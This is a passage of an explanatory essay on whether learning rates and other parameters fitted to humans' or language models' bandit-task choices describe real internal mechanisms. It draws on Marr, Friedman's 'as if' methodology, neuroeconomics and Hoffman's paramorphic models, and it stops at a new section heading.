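# As-if explanation and realism about fitted cognitive models

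## What a fitted learning model says, and three ways to read it

A fitted cognitive model is a mathematical model of learning or deciding whose free parameters researchers set so that the model predicts a system's recorded choices as well as possible. Psychologists and neuroscientists fit such models to people and animals. Researchers have recently begun fitting them to large language models too, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Fitting produces a handful of numbers, such as a learning rate of 0.3, which a paper might report for a student, a monkey or a language model.

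Researchers disagree about what such a statement means. It can be an as-if claim that the participant behaves as it would if it were learning at that rate, which implies nothing about its internal workings. It can also mean that something at work inside the participant helped cause its choices. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists have each argued over some version of this question, mostly before language models existed. Their arguments depend on what the model contains, which is usually two short equations.

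### The task

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, base their tutorial on a standard laboratory game, the two-armed bandit. The participant plays one of two slot machines on each of 1,000 trials. In their version, one machine pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The reward is 1 for a payout and 0 otherwise. The participant does not know the odds at the start and sees only the result of the chosen machine, so they have to weigh staying with a machine that has paid out against trying the other.

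A language model can play the same game through text. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, cast three language models as space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y in search of gold coins. In every prompt, they listed all the earlier visits with their results (Planet X, 100 coins; Planet X, nothing; Planet Y, nothing) and asked where to go next. They cut the reply off after one token, a word or word fragment that language models read and write as a unit, and scored any answer other than X or Y as an unrewarded trial. After 100 trials they had a column of choices and a column of rewards. A human session produces the same two columns, so the same software can fit the same learning model to both.

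### The equations

The learning rule comes from research on conditioning in animals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* traces it to the observation that rewards drove learning only when the animal could not predict them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. Their model keeps a value, Q, for each option: a running estimate of how much reward the option yields. When the participant plays an option and receives reward r, the value of that option changes:

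new Q = Q + alpha × (r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward the model expected. Alpha is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of the error added to the value. Suppose Q is 0.5, alpha is 0.3 and the machine pays 1. The prediction error is 0.5, three tenths of that is 0.15, and Q rises to 0.65. If the next play of the same machine pays nothing, the error is −0.65 and Q drops to 0.455. The value of the other machine does not change.

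One can rearrange the rule, as *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* does, into

new Q = (1 − alpha) × Q + alpha × r

and in this form the value is plainly a weighted average of past rewards. With alpha at 0.3, the latest reward from an option carries a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on, each weight being seven tenths of the last. With alpha at 0.9 the weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, plot this fading for several learning rates, and at 0.9 almost nothing older than two trials has any influence. So alpha has two equally correct descriptions. It is the size of a correction, and it is the speed at which old outcomes stop mattering. The arithmetic is the same, but "correction" suggests a mechanism and "fading" does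 not.

The second equation, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. For options A and B,

P(A) = exp(beta × Q(A)) / [exp(beta × Q(A)) + exp(beta × Q(B))]

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A. Beta is the inverse temperature and sets how strongly a difference in value steers choice. Take the machine whose value has just risen to 0.65 and set it against one worth 0.5, with beta at 5. The difference of 0.15, multiplied by 5, gives 0.75, and the formula returns a probability of about 68%. With beta at zero the choice would be a coin toss whatever the values. With beta at 20 the better machine would win about 95% of the time.

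Both names can be confusing when applied to language models, because engineers also use "learning rate" for the size of the adjustments made to a network during training, and "temperature" for a setting that controls how randomly a finished model picks its words. Alpha and beta are different quantities from these. Wang and colleagues, for instance, set the sampling temperature of their models at values from 0 to 2, and then estimated an inverse temperature from the resulting choices.

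### Fitting

Researchers infer alpha and beta, rather than observing them, by finding the values that would have made the recorded choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood.

A record of three choices is enough to show how fitting works. The participant plays A and wins, plays A again and gets nothing, then plays A a third time. Let both values start at 0.5 and hold beta at 5. With alpha at 0.3, the model gives those choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.68 and 0.44, and their product, about 0.15, is the likelihood of the whole record. With alpha at 0.9, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.12, and the product is only about 0.05. The third probability is so low because a fast learner would probably have switched machines after the loss. No value of alpha does noticeably better on this record than 0.3, so a researcher would report 0.3, although three choices are far too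 few for a reliable estimate.

In a real session the product includes hundreds of probabilities and becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately. The software therefore adds up their logarithms, and flips the sign because most search programs look for a minimum. The result is the negative log likelihood. It would be zero for a model that gave every observed choice a probability of 100%, and it rises as those probabilities fall. A choice to which the model gave 68% adds 0.39, while a choice to which it gave 5% adds 3.0, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. The program tries different combinations of alpha and beta until the total stops falling. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, defines a model's learning rate as the value that minimises the negative log likelihood.

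The search will find a best alpha for any participant, including one who pressed buttons at random, which is one reason Wilson and Collins include a model of random responding among the candidates to fit. Even an excellent fit does not show which inner procedure a participant used, because different computations can produce the same choices.

### Levels of description

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) argued that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on. Most later writers on this subject rely on this distinction. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, which is the right operation because shoppers expect that the order of the goods will not change the total and that buying and returning an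 item will cost nothing. The algorithm might be the one taught in school, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries, but binary numerals would require different steps and give the same totals. The same algorithm can also run on different hardware, since a child with a pencil may follow the same one as the register's wires and transistors.

In the bandit game, the participant has to compute, roughly, how to get the most reward from two machines with unknown odds. Several algorithms could do this. One participant might store a value for each machine and correct it after every result. Another might count wins and plays, or remember only the last few results. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the form of an algorithm, since it specifies what to store and how to change it. But researchers fit it to participants' choices, which show only how a history of rewards maps onto the next decision.

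*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. The top level is the training objective, which is to predict the next token, and the bottom level is the artificial neurons and their connections. Both are unusually easy to observe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that engineers know the hardware and every matrix multiplication that runs on it, but that the procedure by which billions of automatically tuned parameters produce a decision is still hard to work out. That procedure belongs to the middle level, which is where a value or a prediction error would be if a language model has one.

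Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Within the layers, a step called attention lets each token's list take in information from earlier text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" loses its animal associations if "baseball" came before it. Older recurrent networks read one word at a time and compressed everything they had read into a single state of fixed size, which they overwrote at each step.

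The learner in the equation is closer to the older design. It keeps one number per machine and discards each outcome after using it. A transformer's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed while it plays the planet game, so it can learn during the game only by processing the prompt. The prompt contains the whole history at every choice, so the architecture allows a transformer to work without a running value, by looking back over the list of visits and counting recent ones more heavily. It could also build up something like Q while reading through the list.

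### Three readings of "its learning rate is 0.3"

Instrumentalism, the most cautious reading, treats the model as a tool for prediction that need not describe anything inside the system. Discussing mathematical models of perception and motor control, the philosopher Michael Rescorla (not the Rescorla of the learning rule) characterises it as the view that we should not take the models "even semi-literally". An instrumentalist who reports a learning rate of 0.3 claims only that the equations will forecast the participant's choices usefully well with that value. If the forecasts go wrong in a new game, the instrumentalist can refit the model or pick another without retracting anything. Wilson and Collins describe a common use of parameters in this spirit, as a "succinct summary" of a data set.

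Pattern realism is a stronger view, on which a model describes something real if it captures a robust regularity in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) gives a test in *Real Patterns*: a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a frame of 900 black and white dots might form a row of dark bars with some specks of noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, but giving the rule for the bars and then the exceptions takes far fewer. If there is so much noise that listing the exceptions cancels the saving, there is no real pattern.

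Dennett's test applies to choices almost unchanged, because a negative log likelihood computed with base-2 logarithms is a length in bits. A plain list of 100 choices between X and Y takes 100 bits. If the model gave each of those choices a probability of 68%, anyone who shares the model can transmit them in about 56 bits, plus the bits needed to state the equations and the two parameters. The parameters must be counted because a model could otherwise fit perfectly while predicting nothing. Wilson and Collins imagine one with a parameter for each choice, set to the choice itself, which in Dennett's terms is just the full list again. If a record consists almost entirely of X, nearly any description will compress it, so the learning model is supported only if it compresses the record more than "usually X" does.

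The claim that 0.3 describes a real pattern can also turn out to be false. If the figure rises to 0.8 when slot machines replace planets and the rewards stay the same, the pattern was not robust, or it belonged to the planet game rather than the participant.

According to computational realism, the model's quantities correspond to internal states or operations that cause the choices. The participant had an internal state that stood for 0.5 before the reward and 0.65 after it, something compared the reward with that state, and the choice depended on the outcome. This view has consequences that cannot be tested using only a record of choices. If an experimenter could directly change the state for machine A from 0.65 back to 0.5, the probability of choosing A should fall from 68% to 50%. Directly changing an internal state to see its effects is called an intervention, and only a computational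 realist has to predict the result. Realists can still accept that a model is only approximately true, as Rescorla does in defending realism about well-confirmed models of the mind. He also grants that these models vary widely in merit.

None of this depends on a general philosophy of science. Someone can believe that electrons exist and still be an instrumentalist about a particular learning model fitted to a chatbot.

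Papers tend to use realist language before they argue for it. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* defines Q as an "internal representation of subjective value". The adolescence study calls a statistical regression on its participants' choices "descriptive" and says that learning models fitted to those choices give a more "mechanistic" understanding. Since the choices are the same, the extra mechanism can only have come from the form of the equations. *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* objects to this habit from within the field. It argues that researchers too often assume that a parameter measures one specific process, when the evidence suggests that it captures different things in different tasks.

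### Variables and parameters

One can be a realist about some parts of a fitted model and not others, because the model contains two kinds of quantity. Value and prediction error are variables that take a new number on every trial, and the fitted model's equations yield the whole series. Alpha and beta are parameters, and as Lockwood and Klein-Flügge explain, each usually has a single number for an entire session.

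A realist about a variable claims that the participant represents it. The value of machine A went from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0.455, and if the participant represents that value, some internal state should have changed in step with it. Neuroscientists use fitted models this way when they search brain recordings for activity that rises and falls with the trial-by-trial values. Representation here can have Marr's sense, in which a system represents a quantity when it makes it explicit in a form that later steps can use.

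A constant such as a learning rate can't be followed in that way, but it can still be real as the strength of a process, and the participant need not store the number anywhere. The stiffness of a spring is real in this sense. It determines how far the spring stretches under a given load, yet no part of the spring contains a record of it. Similarly, if rewards alter some internal state, and each alteration closes three tenths of the gap between expectation and outcome, then the learning rate is 0.3 whether or not anything inside the participant represents that number.

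That does require an updating process whose strength is alpha. Suppose a transformer rereads the list of visits at each choice instead of keeping a running value, and weights a planet's latest result by 0.3, the one before by 0.21 and the one before that by 0.147. The fit will still return an alpha of 0.3. This number will correctly describe how fast old outcomes lose their influence on the transformer's choices, which is all a pattern realist means by it, but the transformer will not have computed a prediction error or learned anything at that rate.

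## As-if models in economics

Economists have long modelled people's behaviour with equations that they readily admit those people don't solve. Milton Friedman wrote the best-known defence of this practice in 1953, and the phrase "as if" has been associated with him ever since.

### Friedman's argument

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) defended the theory that a firm expands its output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. In the late 1930s and the 1940s, several economists had asked businessmen how they set prices. The businessmen tended to say that they charged average cost and adjusted that price when the market made them, and the economists concluded that the theory was unrealistic. Friedman compared these surveys to asking eighty-year-olds to account for their long lives. He argued that the economists should have asked whether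 the theory predicted what happened in markets, and whether any rival predicted it better.

Friedman begins with an example from physics. In a vacuum, a falling object covers ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32, so it drops 64 feet in two seconds. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thinks it is foolish to ask whether that is close enough to zero for the formula to work until someone specifies what is falling. Unlike a feather, a compact ball dropped from a roof lands almost exactly when the formula predicts, so it behaves as if it were falling in a vacuum.

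His next example is the leaves on a tree, which usually grow more densely on the south side, but less so on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades that side. One can predict this pattern by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, knows the relevant physics and can move instantly to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but they grow better where there is more light, which produces the same pattern. Likewise, one could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he works out the angles from the laws of mechanics. Nobody thinks he does, but he would not be an expert if he could not somehow reach roughly the same result.

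Friedman treats firms like the billiard player, and adds an argument about selection. A firm may make its decisions by habit or pure chance, but if they happen to come close to those that would maximise its returns, the firm prospers and expands. Otherwise it loses money and survives only as long as outsiders keep funding it. After enough competition, the surviving firms will look like maximisers, whatever their managers were thinking.

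This argument explains why a false description might predict well. There is no such explanation for a learning rate fitted to someone's choices, because the software estimates it after the choices have been made and nothing in a bandit game eliminates participants who learn in some other way.

Friedman's rule for testing theories is separate from his factual claim about businessmen. The rule is that researchers should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena they want it to explain, and should not treat the realism of its assumptions as an additional test. A critic can reject this rule and still accept that businessmen do not literally solve simultaneous equations. A psychologist who accepts the rule can judge a learning model only by the choices it predicts, without knowing whether the participant computes a prediction error, but the rule gives no reason to think that the participant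 doesn't.

Friedman also warns that an assumption that works for one purpose may not work for another. Suppose economists assume that firms will try to gain monopoly power by any means, and correctly predict which industries will adopt a certain system of delivered prices. It does not follow that prosecutors who make a similar assumption will find letters proving a conspiracy. Friedman says the first success should raise our confidence in the second prediction, but how much is hard to state and depends on how closely related the two kinds of phenomena are. Predicting choices and predicting the internal states behind them are likewise different purposes.

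### The critics, and a realist Friedman

Paul Samuelson attacked Friedman's essay in 1963, using the name "F-twist" for the view that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are accurate enough, however unrealistic its assumptions. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, takes the use of only an initial as a sign that Samuelson knew he might be misreading Friedman. Samuelson objected that a theory implies its own assumptions, so a false assumption is already a false consequence. Friedman's essay contains the reply that only consequences about the phenomena in question count, and that the theory of the firm is about markets rather than managers' thoughts. But this reply depends on who decides what a theory is about. An instrumentalist will say that a learning model is about choices, while a computational realist will say it is also about the states that cause them.

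The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected in 1981 that Friedman had misdescribed what scientists do when they assume something false, and Mäki develops the point in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*. A physicist who "assumes a vacuum" for a cannonball may mean that air resistance makes too little difference to matter, or that the formula applies only where air resistance is that small. Both claims are true. Understood in either way, the assumption is a factual claim that someone could check, and the scientist could be wrong about it.

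Mäki also argues that profit maximisation is a poor match for the vacuum. Physicists assume a vacuum to set aside air resistance and leave gravity acting alone. In the theory of the firm, the profit motive corresponds to gravity, because it is the cause that is supposed to produce the firm's behaviour. The further assumption that no other motive matters corresponds to the vacuum. The same distinction applies to a learning model fitted to someone's choices. The assumption that only past rewards affect the choices resembles the vacuum, and is harmless if boredom and a fondness for the left-hand button have little effect. The assumption that prediction errors change the values resembles gravity, and showing that boredom hardly matters does nothing to show that prediction errors exist.

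Both Mäki and Hoover deny that Friedman's essay commits him to instrumentalism. Mäki finds two uses of "as if" in it. In one, things behave as if certain real forces were the only ones acting, which a realist can accept. In the other, things behave as if certain forces existed, although everyone knows that they don't. Friedman's general statements fit the realist use, but his example of the leaves does not, and Mäki openly excludes it from his reconstruction. He also declines to guess what Friedman believed.

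Hoover concludes from how Friedman worked that he was a causal realist, someone who wants to discover the true mechanisms behind what we observe. In 1963, Friedman and Anna Schwartz imagined finding that the production of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen ahead of the American economy for ninety years, with correlations as good as those for the money supply. They wrote that even this would not persuade them to adopt a pin theory of the business cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can conceive of a channel through which they could affect the rest of it. Hoover's argument is convincing about Friedman's work as a monetary historian but weaker as a reading of his essay. Hoover acknowledges that most economists have taken the essay as permission not to worry about whether their assumptions are true.

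### Three kinds of as-if claim

Musgrave complained that the logic of as-if statements was "terribly unclear". Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, tries to clear it up by separating what a speaker asserts from what the speaker only mentions. Someone who says that A behaves as if it were B makes a claim about A's behaviour but does not assert the underlying attribution, that A is B. Lehtinen then sorts as-if claims by the speaker's reason for not asserting the attribution.

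Sometimes people say "as if" because the inaccuracy is negligible. An economist may say that people behave as if they optimise, knowing that they don't, because the difference will not affect the market-level result under study. Lehtinen also puts the falling ball in this category, although in that case the claim about behaviour is very nearly true.

In other cases the speaker says something false about a person's mind in order to describe their behaviour accurately, as with the billiard player. Lehtinen's own example is a simulation of elections in which voters act as if they had received noisy numerical signals about everyone else's preferences and calculated probabilities from them. The derivation takes four pages, and he thinks it would be foolhardy to claim that voters could do it. But he argues that the model, though it misdescribes how voters calculate, is still realistic in an important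 way, because it captures how real voters weigh a candidate's chances against how much they care about the outcome.

Finally, someone who makes an as-if claim may not be committed to any view about the mind. When the game theorist Ken Binmore writes that a character, Eve, chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of a utility function, he is not guessing at her thoughts, and he would write the same thing if he knew what she was thinking.

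"The agent learns as if by prediction errors" could be a claim of any of these kinds. An economist who uses the learning rule to simulate a million shoppers, knowing that it gets individual shoppers slightly wrong, accepts a negligible inaccuracy. A researcher who says it of a language model, having established that the model rereads its list of past results and never computes an error, makes a false ascription, though computing an error may not count as mental. A researcher who has only a record of choices, and takes no position on what produced them, makes no commitment. A good fit alone justifies at most this last kind of claim.

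Lehtinen's account also offers a test of what a researcher believes. He denies that "as if" can properly express uncertainty about whether A is B, because a speaker who would withdraw "A behaves as if it were B" on learning that A is not B was committed to A being B all along. For example, a researcher was a computational realist from the start if they would stop saying "the participant learns as if by prediction errors" once someone proved that the participant computes none, even though the model still fit the choices. Mäki is more permissive and lets "as if" introduce a hypothesis about causes that later research should settle.

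### Utility functions that nobody computes

Binmore's way of talking comes from revealed preference theory, which derives utilities from choices. Suppose Eve picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. We can describe her by giving tea a utility of 3, coffee 2 and water 1, and saying that she always picks the drink with the higher number. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would describe her equally well. If she picked water over tea instead, her choices would form a cycle and no numbers would work.

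A representation theorem generalises this by showing that if choices meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function that describes them. According to *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, a consistency rule of this sort is all that utility maximisation implies about choice when nobody can observe utility directly. The theorem does not establish that Eve, or anything in her head, computes the function. It would still hold if she followed habit or looked up her answers in a book.

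For gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four conditions, which *The description–experience gap* lists as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Roughly, Eve can compare any two gambles, her preferences never run in a circle, tiny changes in the odds never cause sudden reversals, and mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change which of them she prefers. If she meets all four conditions, there is a function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u, meaning the average of u weighted by the odds.

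*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* states that choices under risk fix utility up to a positive affine transformation, which means that one may multiply it by any positive number and add any number without changing the predicted choices. For example, Eve can have $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100, and her utility u is 0 for winning nothing, 0.7 for $40 and 1 for $100. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so she takes the $40. If we replace u with 2u + 3, the three utilities become 3, 4.4 and 5, the coin toss comes to 4, and she still takes the $40. The same holds for every pair of gambles, because the expected value of 2u + 3 is always twice the expected value of u, plus 3, so the order never changes. If we instead square u, the $40 drops to 0.49 while the coin toss stays at 0.5, so the predicted choice becomes the coin toss.

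So we cannot tell from Eve's choices whether the utility of $40 is 0.7 or 4.4. Binmore goes further and calls it the "causal utility fallacy" to say that someone chose an option because its utility was greater. In his theory, the option has the greater utility because the person chooses it.

Part of this carries over to the learning model. If we double every reward and every value, add 3 to each, and halve beta from 5 to 2.5, two machines worth 0.65 and 0.5 become worth 4.3 and 4, but the probability of choosing the better one is still 68%. The prediction errors also double, but the learning rule corrects the same fraction of each, so alpha stays the same. Choices alone therefore determine alpha in a way that they do not determine the size of a value or a prediction error.

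The fallacy Binmore identifies does not apply to prediction errors, however. His utility is by definition a summary of choices, so it could not have caused them. A prediction error is the result of a subtraction that a brain or a computer might really perform. Whether a given participant performs it is an empirical question that can't be settled by the model's definition.

### The case for mindless economics

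In the early 2000s, some economists began to argue that brain scans and psychological experiments had refuted standard economic models. The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), which had circulated for years before publication.

Slides for a related talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, compare two statements about risk aversion. The first is that much of it comes from fear, which traces largely to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. The second is that a person is risk averse if and only if their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that these statements do not conflict, because "risk aversion" means different things in the two disciplines. In their view, economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so facts about the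 brain cannot refute them. An otherwise critical Econlib post (2006) found this core argument perfectly sensible, since nobody would accept a study of cats as a disproof of a theorem about prime numbers.

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, draw out a second argument. If two models predict different choices, economists can use ordinary choice data to decide between them. If the models predict the same choices, economists have no reason to care which is right.

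Some critics replied that economists do not follow this rule themselves. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard theory has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* accuses Gul and Pesendorfer of being insensitive to how scientists test theories in practice. The dilemma seems to assume that a researcher can see every choice two models predict, but researchers have only a limited set of observations. *Testing models at the neural level reveals how the brain computes subjective value* (Williams, Burke and colleagues, 2021) points out that many models of preference make extremely similar predictions about behaviour, and recommends comparing the models against neural data too.

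Caplin and Dean accept Gul and Pesendorfer's challenge as fair and try to meet it. They imagine a shopper who looks at items one after another, stops at some point, and takes the best one she has seen. If she chooses x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday, she may not have noticed x on Tuesday. Because the model allows explanations like this, it fits any record of final choices, so such records can't test it.

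They therefore proposed to record the search as well. Participants click on whichever lottery they currently like best and can switch as often as they want, while the computer fixes their choice at a random, unannounced moment, so they have a reason to keep their selection up to date. Someone who switches from y to x has evidently seen both, and if she later switches back to y, that counts against the model. The researchers show that the same simple model could explain why people choose inconsistently or stick with the status quo, so the extra data bear on behaviour that economists care about. Even if the clicks are just more choices, as one could object, a better experiment can then turn part of a hidden process into choice data.

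The neuroscientist Paul Glimcher made a bolder reply in his 2011 book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, which contrasted "as if" models with "because" models. In an as-if model, a person chooses as if comparing the utilities of an apple and an orange. In a because model, the person takes the apple because the neurons encoding its value were more active than those encoding the orange's. Camerer describes this in *A Review Essay about Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis by Paul Glimcher* as an attempt to link economic, psychological and neural levels of explanation.

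As-if and because models may have identical equations, but a because model can be proved wrong in more ways. It ties value to neurons' firing rates, so the size of a value is no longer a matter of convention, and recordings could show that no neurons behave as the model requires. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, thinks the evidence already favours the because model. He cites neurons in two frontal regions that encode the subjective value of goods, and evidence that damage to the same regions disrupts economic choices.

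Gul and Pesendorfer's first argument still holds for an economist who makes claims only about choices. A psychologist who fits a learning model and then describes Q as an internal representation of value can't rely on it, because that description is a claim about the participant's mind, and evidence about the mind can refute it.

### When conditions change

The main practical worry about as-if models is that they may fail without warning in new conditions. Friedman wrote that the important problem with the falling-body formula was to specify the circumstances in which it works, and he considered a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. The formula does worse there than at street level, even though the thinner air makes the vacuum assumption closer to the truth. It predicts that the ball will hit the ground at nearly 950 miles an hour, but a real ball reaches its top speed well before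 it lands.

Friedman used this example to show that checking a theory's assumptions does not reveal where it will work. The example also shows that we can find this out by studying the mechanism the theory leaves out. Air resistance increases with speed, and a ball that falls for miles moves fast enough for even thin air to hold it back. Physicists can predict that the simple formula will fail here because they have studied air resistance. Friedman himself mentions that a more general theory of falling bodies covers such cases.

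Friedman also preferred a more general theory for his leaves, in which they grow better where there is more sun. But he did not use it to work out where the sunlight hypothesis would fail. He wrote of the circumstances in which that hypothesis holds, "I do not know what these circumstances are or how to define them." He supposed that the kind of tree and the soil would matter. If a gardener put up a screen on the south side of a tree in August, leaves that could move anywhere instantly would be on the other side by evening. Real leaves would stay where they were, and the pattern would change only as new ones grew. Years of measurements on undisturbed trees would have supported the hypothesis without revealing this failure, but anyone who knew how leaves grow could have predicted it.

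Selection has similar limits. It can make firms look like maximisers only where competition has had time to remove the others, so the argument gives little reason to trust the model in a new market or for a company that survives on subsidies. The economist Gary Becker, whom Lehtinen quotes, thought that even in the standard case it was easy to construct counterexamples in which surviving firms do not act like maximisers. He thought the argument showed only that irrational firms must still stay within their budgets. In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that anyone who relies on selection should study how it works and make it part of the theory.

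People's choices between gambles can change with how they learn the odds. They tend to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds, and too little when they learn them by trying the gambles repeatedly. *The description–experience gap* takes its title from this difference. The money and the probabilities can be the same in both versions, so there is no obvious reason for a utility model to treat them differently, and researchers would not have learned of the difference from a close fit to choices of one kind.

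In Friedman's defence, no theory comes with a complete list of its exceptions. He counted the list as part of the hypothesis and expected it to change as experience accumulated. That is reasonable for a forecaster whose conditions rarely change and who can tolerate discovering exceptions through failed predictions. It is less helpful to someone who needs to know beforehand whether the theory will hold in a new situation.

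Imagine two people playing the slot machines from the bandit game. One keeps a running value for each machine in her head. The other writes each result in a notebook and rereads it before every choice, giving more weight to recent results. If the weight she gives a result shrinks at the right rate as it gets older, the software estimates the same learning rate for both players and predicts their next choices equally well. But if someone takes the notebook away, the second player has to guess, while the first carries on as before.

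## As-if models in psychology and the demand for process

Psychologists have less excuse than economists for leaving the mind out of a theory, because they study the mind. Yet many of their most successful models predict what people will decide without describing how. Some psychologists have defended this practice, while others have demanded models of the decision process.

### Paramorphic models

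Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe how clinicians turn test scores and symptoms into a judgment about a patient. He gave judges profiles made up entirely of numbers, asked them to rate each person, and fitted a weighted sum to the ratings:

judgment = w1 × score 1 + w2 × score 2 + ...

The weights are free parameters, like alpha and beta in the learning model, and he chose the ones that brought the sum closest to the judge's ratings. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. For one of them, Judge 15, the best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with the ratings. The judges rated the same profiles again several days later, and Judge 15's reliability was 0.876, so the weighted sum matched the judge's ratings more closely than the judge's own repeat ratings did.

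Hoffman nonetheless argued that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. Suppose a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, where X and Y are two positive scores. They also equal the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, which is algebraically the same. We couldn't tell from the ratings which expression the judge was using, if either.

He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. The formula is correct and useful, but it doesn't show this difference. Likewise, a paramorphic model of a judge captures how the judgments depend on the information, but may not describe the judge's thinking.

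A fitted model can even give weight to information that the judge never saw. In one of his numerical examples, the ratings correlate 0.4 with one score and not at all with a second, while the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. Ordinary regression gives the second score a weight of −0.57, and would do so even if the judge never saw that score. Hoffman proposed another measure of importance, under which the second score has a value of zero.

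Hoffman also tested a formula based on a judge's own account. Psychologist D rated people's sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire and claimed to look for an overall pattern in which, for example, some scales mattered only in pairs and only when both were extreme. Hoffman's formula correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. He wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that one psychologist was a small sample. By his own argument, the weighted sum's slightly better fit does not show that D was adding up scores either.

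Weighted sums predict many kinds of judge well, even one who multiplies. Suppose a judge multiplies two scores, each a whole number from 1 to 5. If the scores are unrelated and all values are equally common, the product still correlates 0.95 with the plain sum, because raising either score raises both the product and the sum. The two formulas differ mostly on lopsided profiles. Scores of 5 and 1 rank above scores of 3 and 2 if the judge adds, but below them if the judge multiplies. Lopsided profiles are rare when scores tend to rise and fall together, and inconsistency in the judge's ratings makes the remaining differences hard to see.

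A weighted sum can also reproduce some rules of thumb exactly. Suppose a nurse decides which of two patients should see the doctor first. She picks the one with a fever. If both or neither have one, she picks the one with a cough, and if that doesn't separate them, the one with a rash. She never adds anything up, but she always picks the patient who would have the higher total if a fever were worth 4 points, a cough 2 and a rash 1, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together.

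### Rational analysis

Hoffman began with judgments and looked for a formula, whereas the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990 that researchers begin with the problem the mind has to solve. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, quotes Anderson's complaint that psychologists pulled mechanisms out of an "infinite grab bag" and could justify them only by their predictions.

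Anderson's alternative, rational analysis, has six steps, which van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) describe in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. The researcher specifies the mind's goals, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour under those conditions, compares it with the data, and repeats the process to refine the theory. With memory, for example, keeping a fact ready for use takes resources, and a fact that nobody has needed for years is less likely to be useful tomorrow. A researcher can derive a sensible rate of forgetting from assumptions like these without knowing how the brain stores anything.

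The best answer may take far too long to compute. A doctor might want to find the most probable combination of diseases behind a set of symptoms. With 10 possible diseases, each present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations. With 50, there are about a million billion, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 35 years. Clever methods can skip many of the combinations, but problems of this kind are, in general, NP-hard. If P does not equal NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

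Van Rooij and colleagues go further and write that every algorithm for an NP-hard function needs exponential time. NP-hardness never implied that much, and the best-known conjecture supporting the claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has since been disproved. OpenAI announced the proof in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, in time roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than an exponential but much faster than any polynomial. The constraint on psychological theories is therefore that people should be able to compute the proposed function in polynomial time. This is a rougher guide to what a brain can manage, because a running time can outgrow every polynomial and still be tolerable for small problems.

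Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, two leading advocates of rational analysis, admit that many of its optimal calculations are intractable, meaning too slow to be feasible. They see no contradiction, pointing out that aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, even though birds know nothing about it. Likewise, people need algorithms that work, but they don't need to do the calculations that would show why those algorithms work. Chater and Oaksford therefore distinguish rational description, in which behaviour roughly matches the result of a calculation, from rational calculation, in which the person carries it out. This is close to Friedman's argument about the billiard player.

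### Five meanings of "as if"

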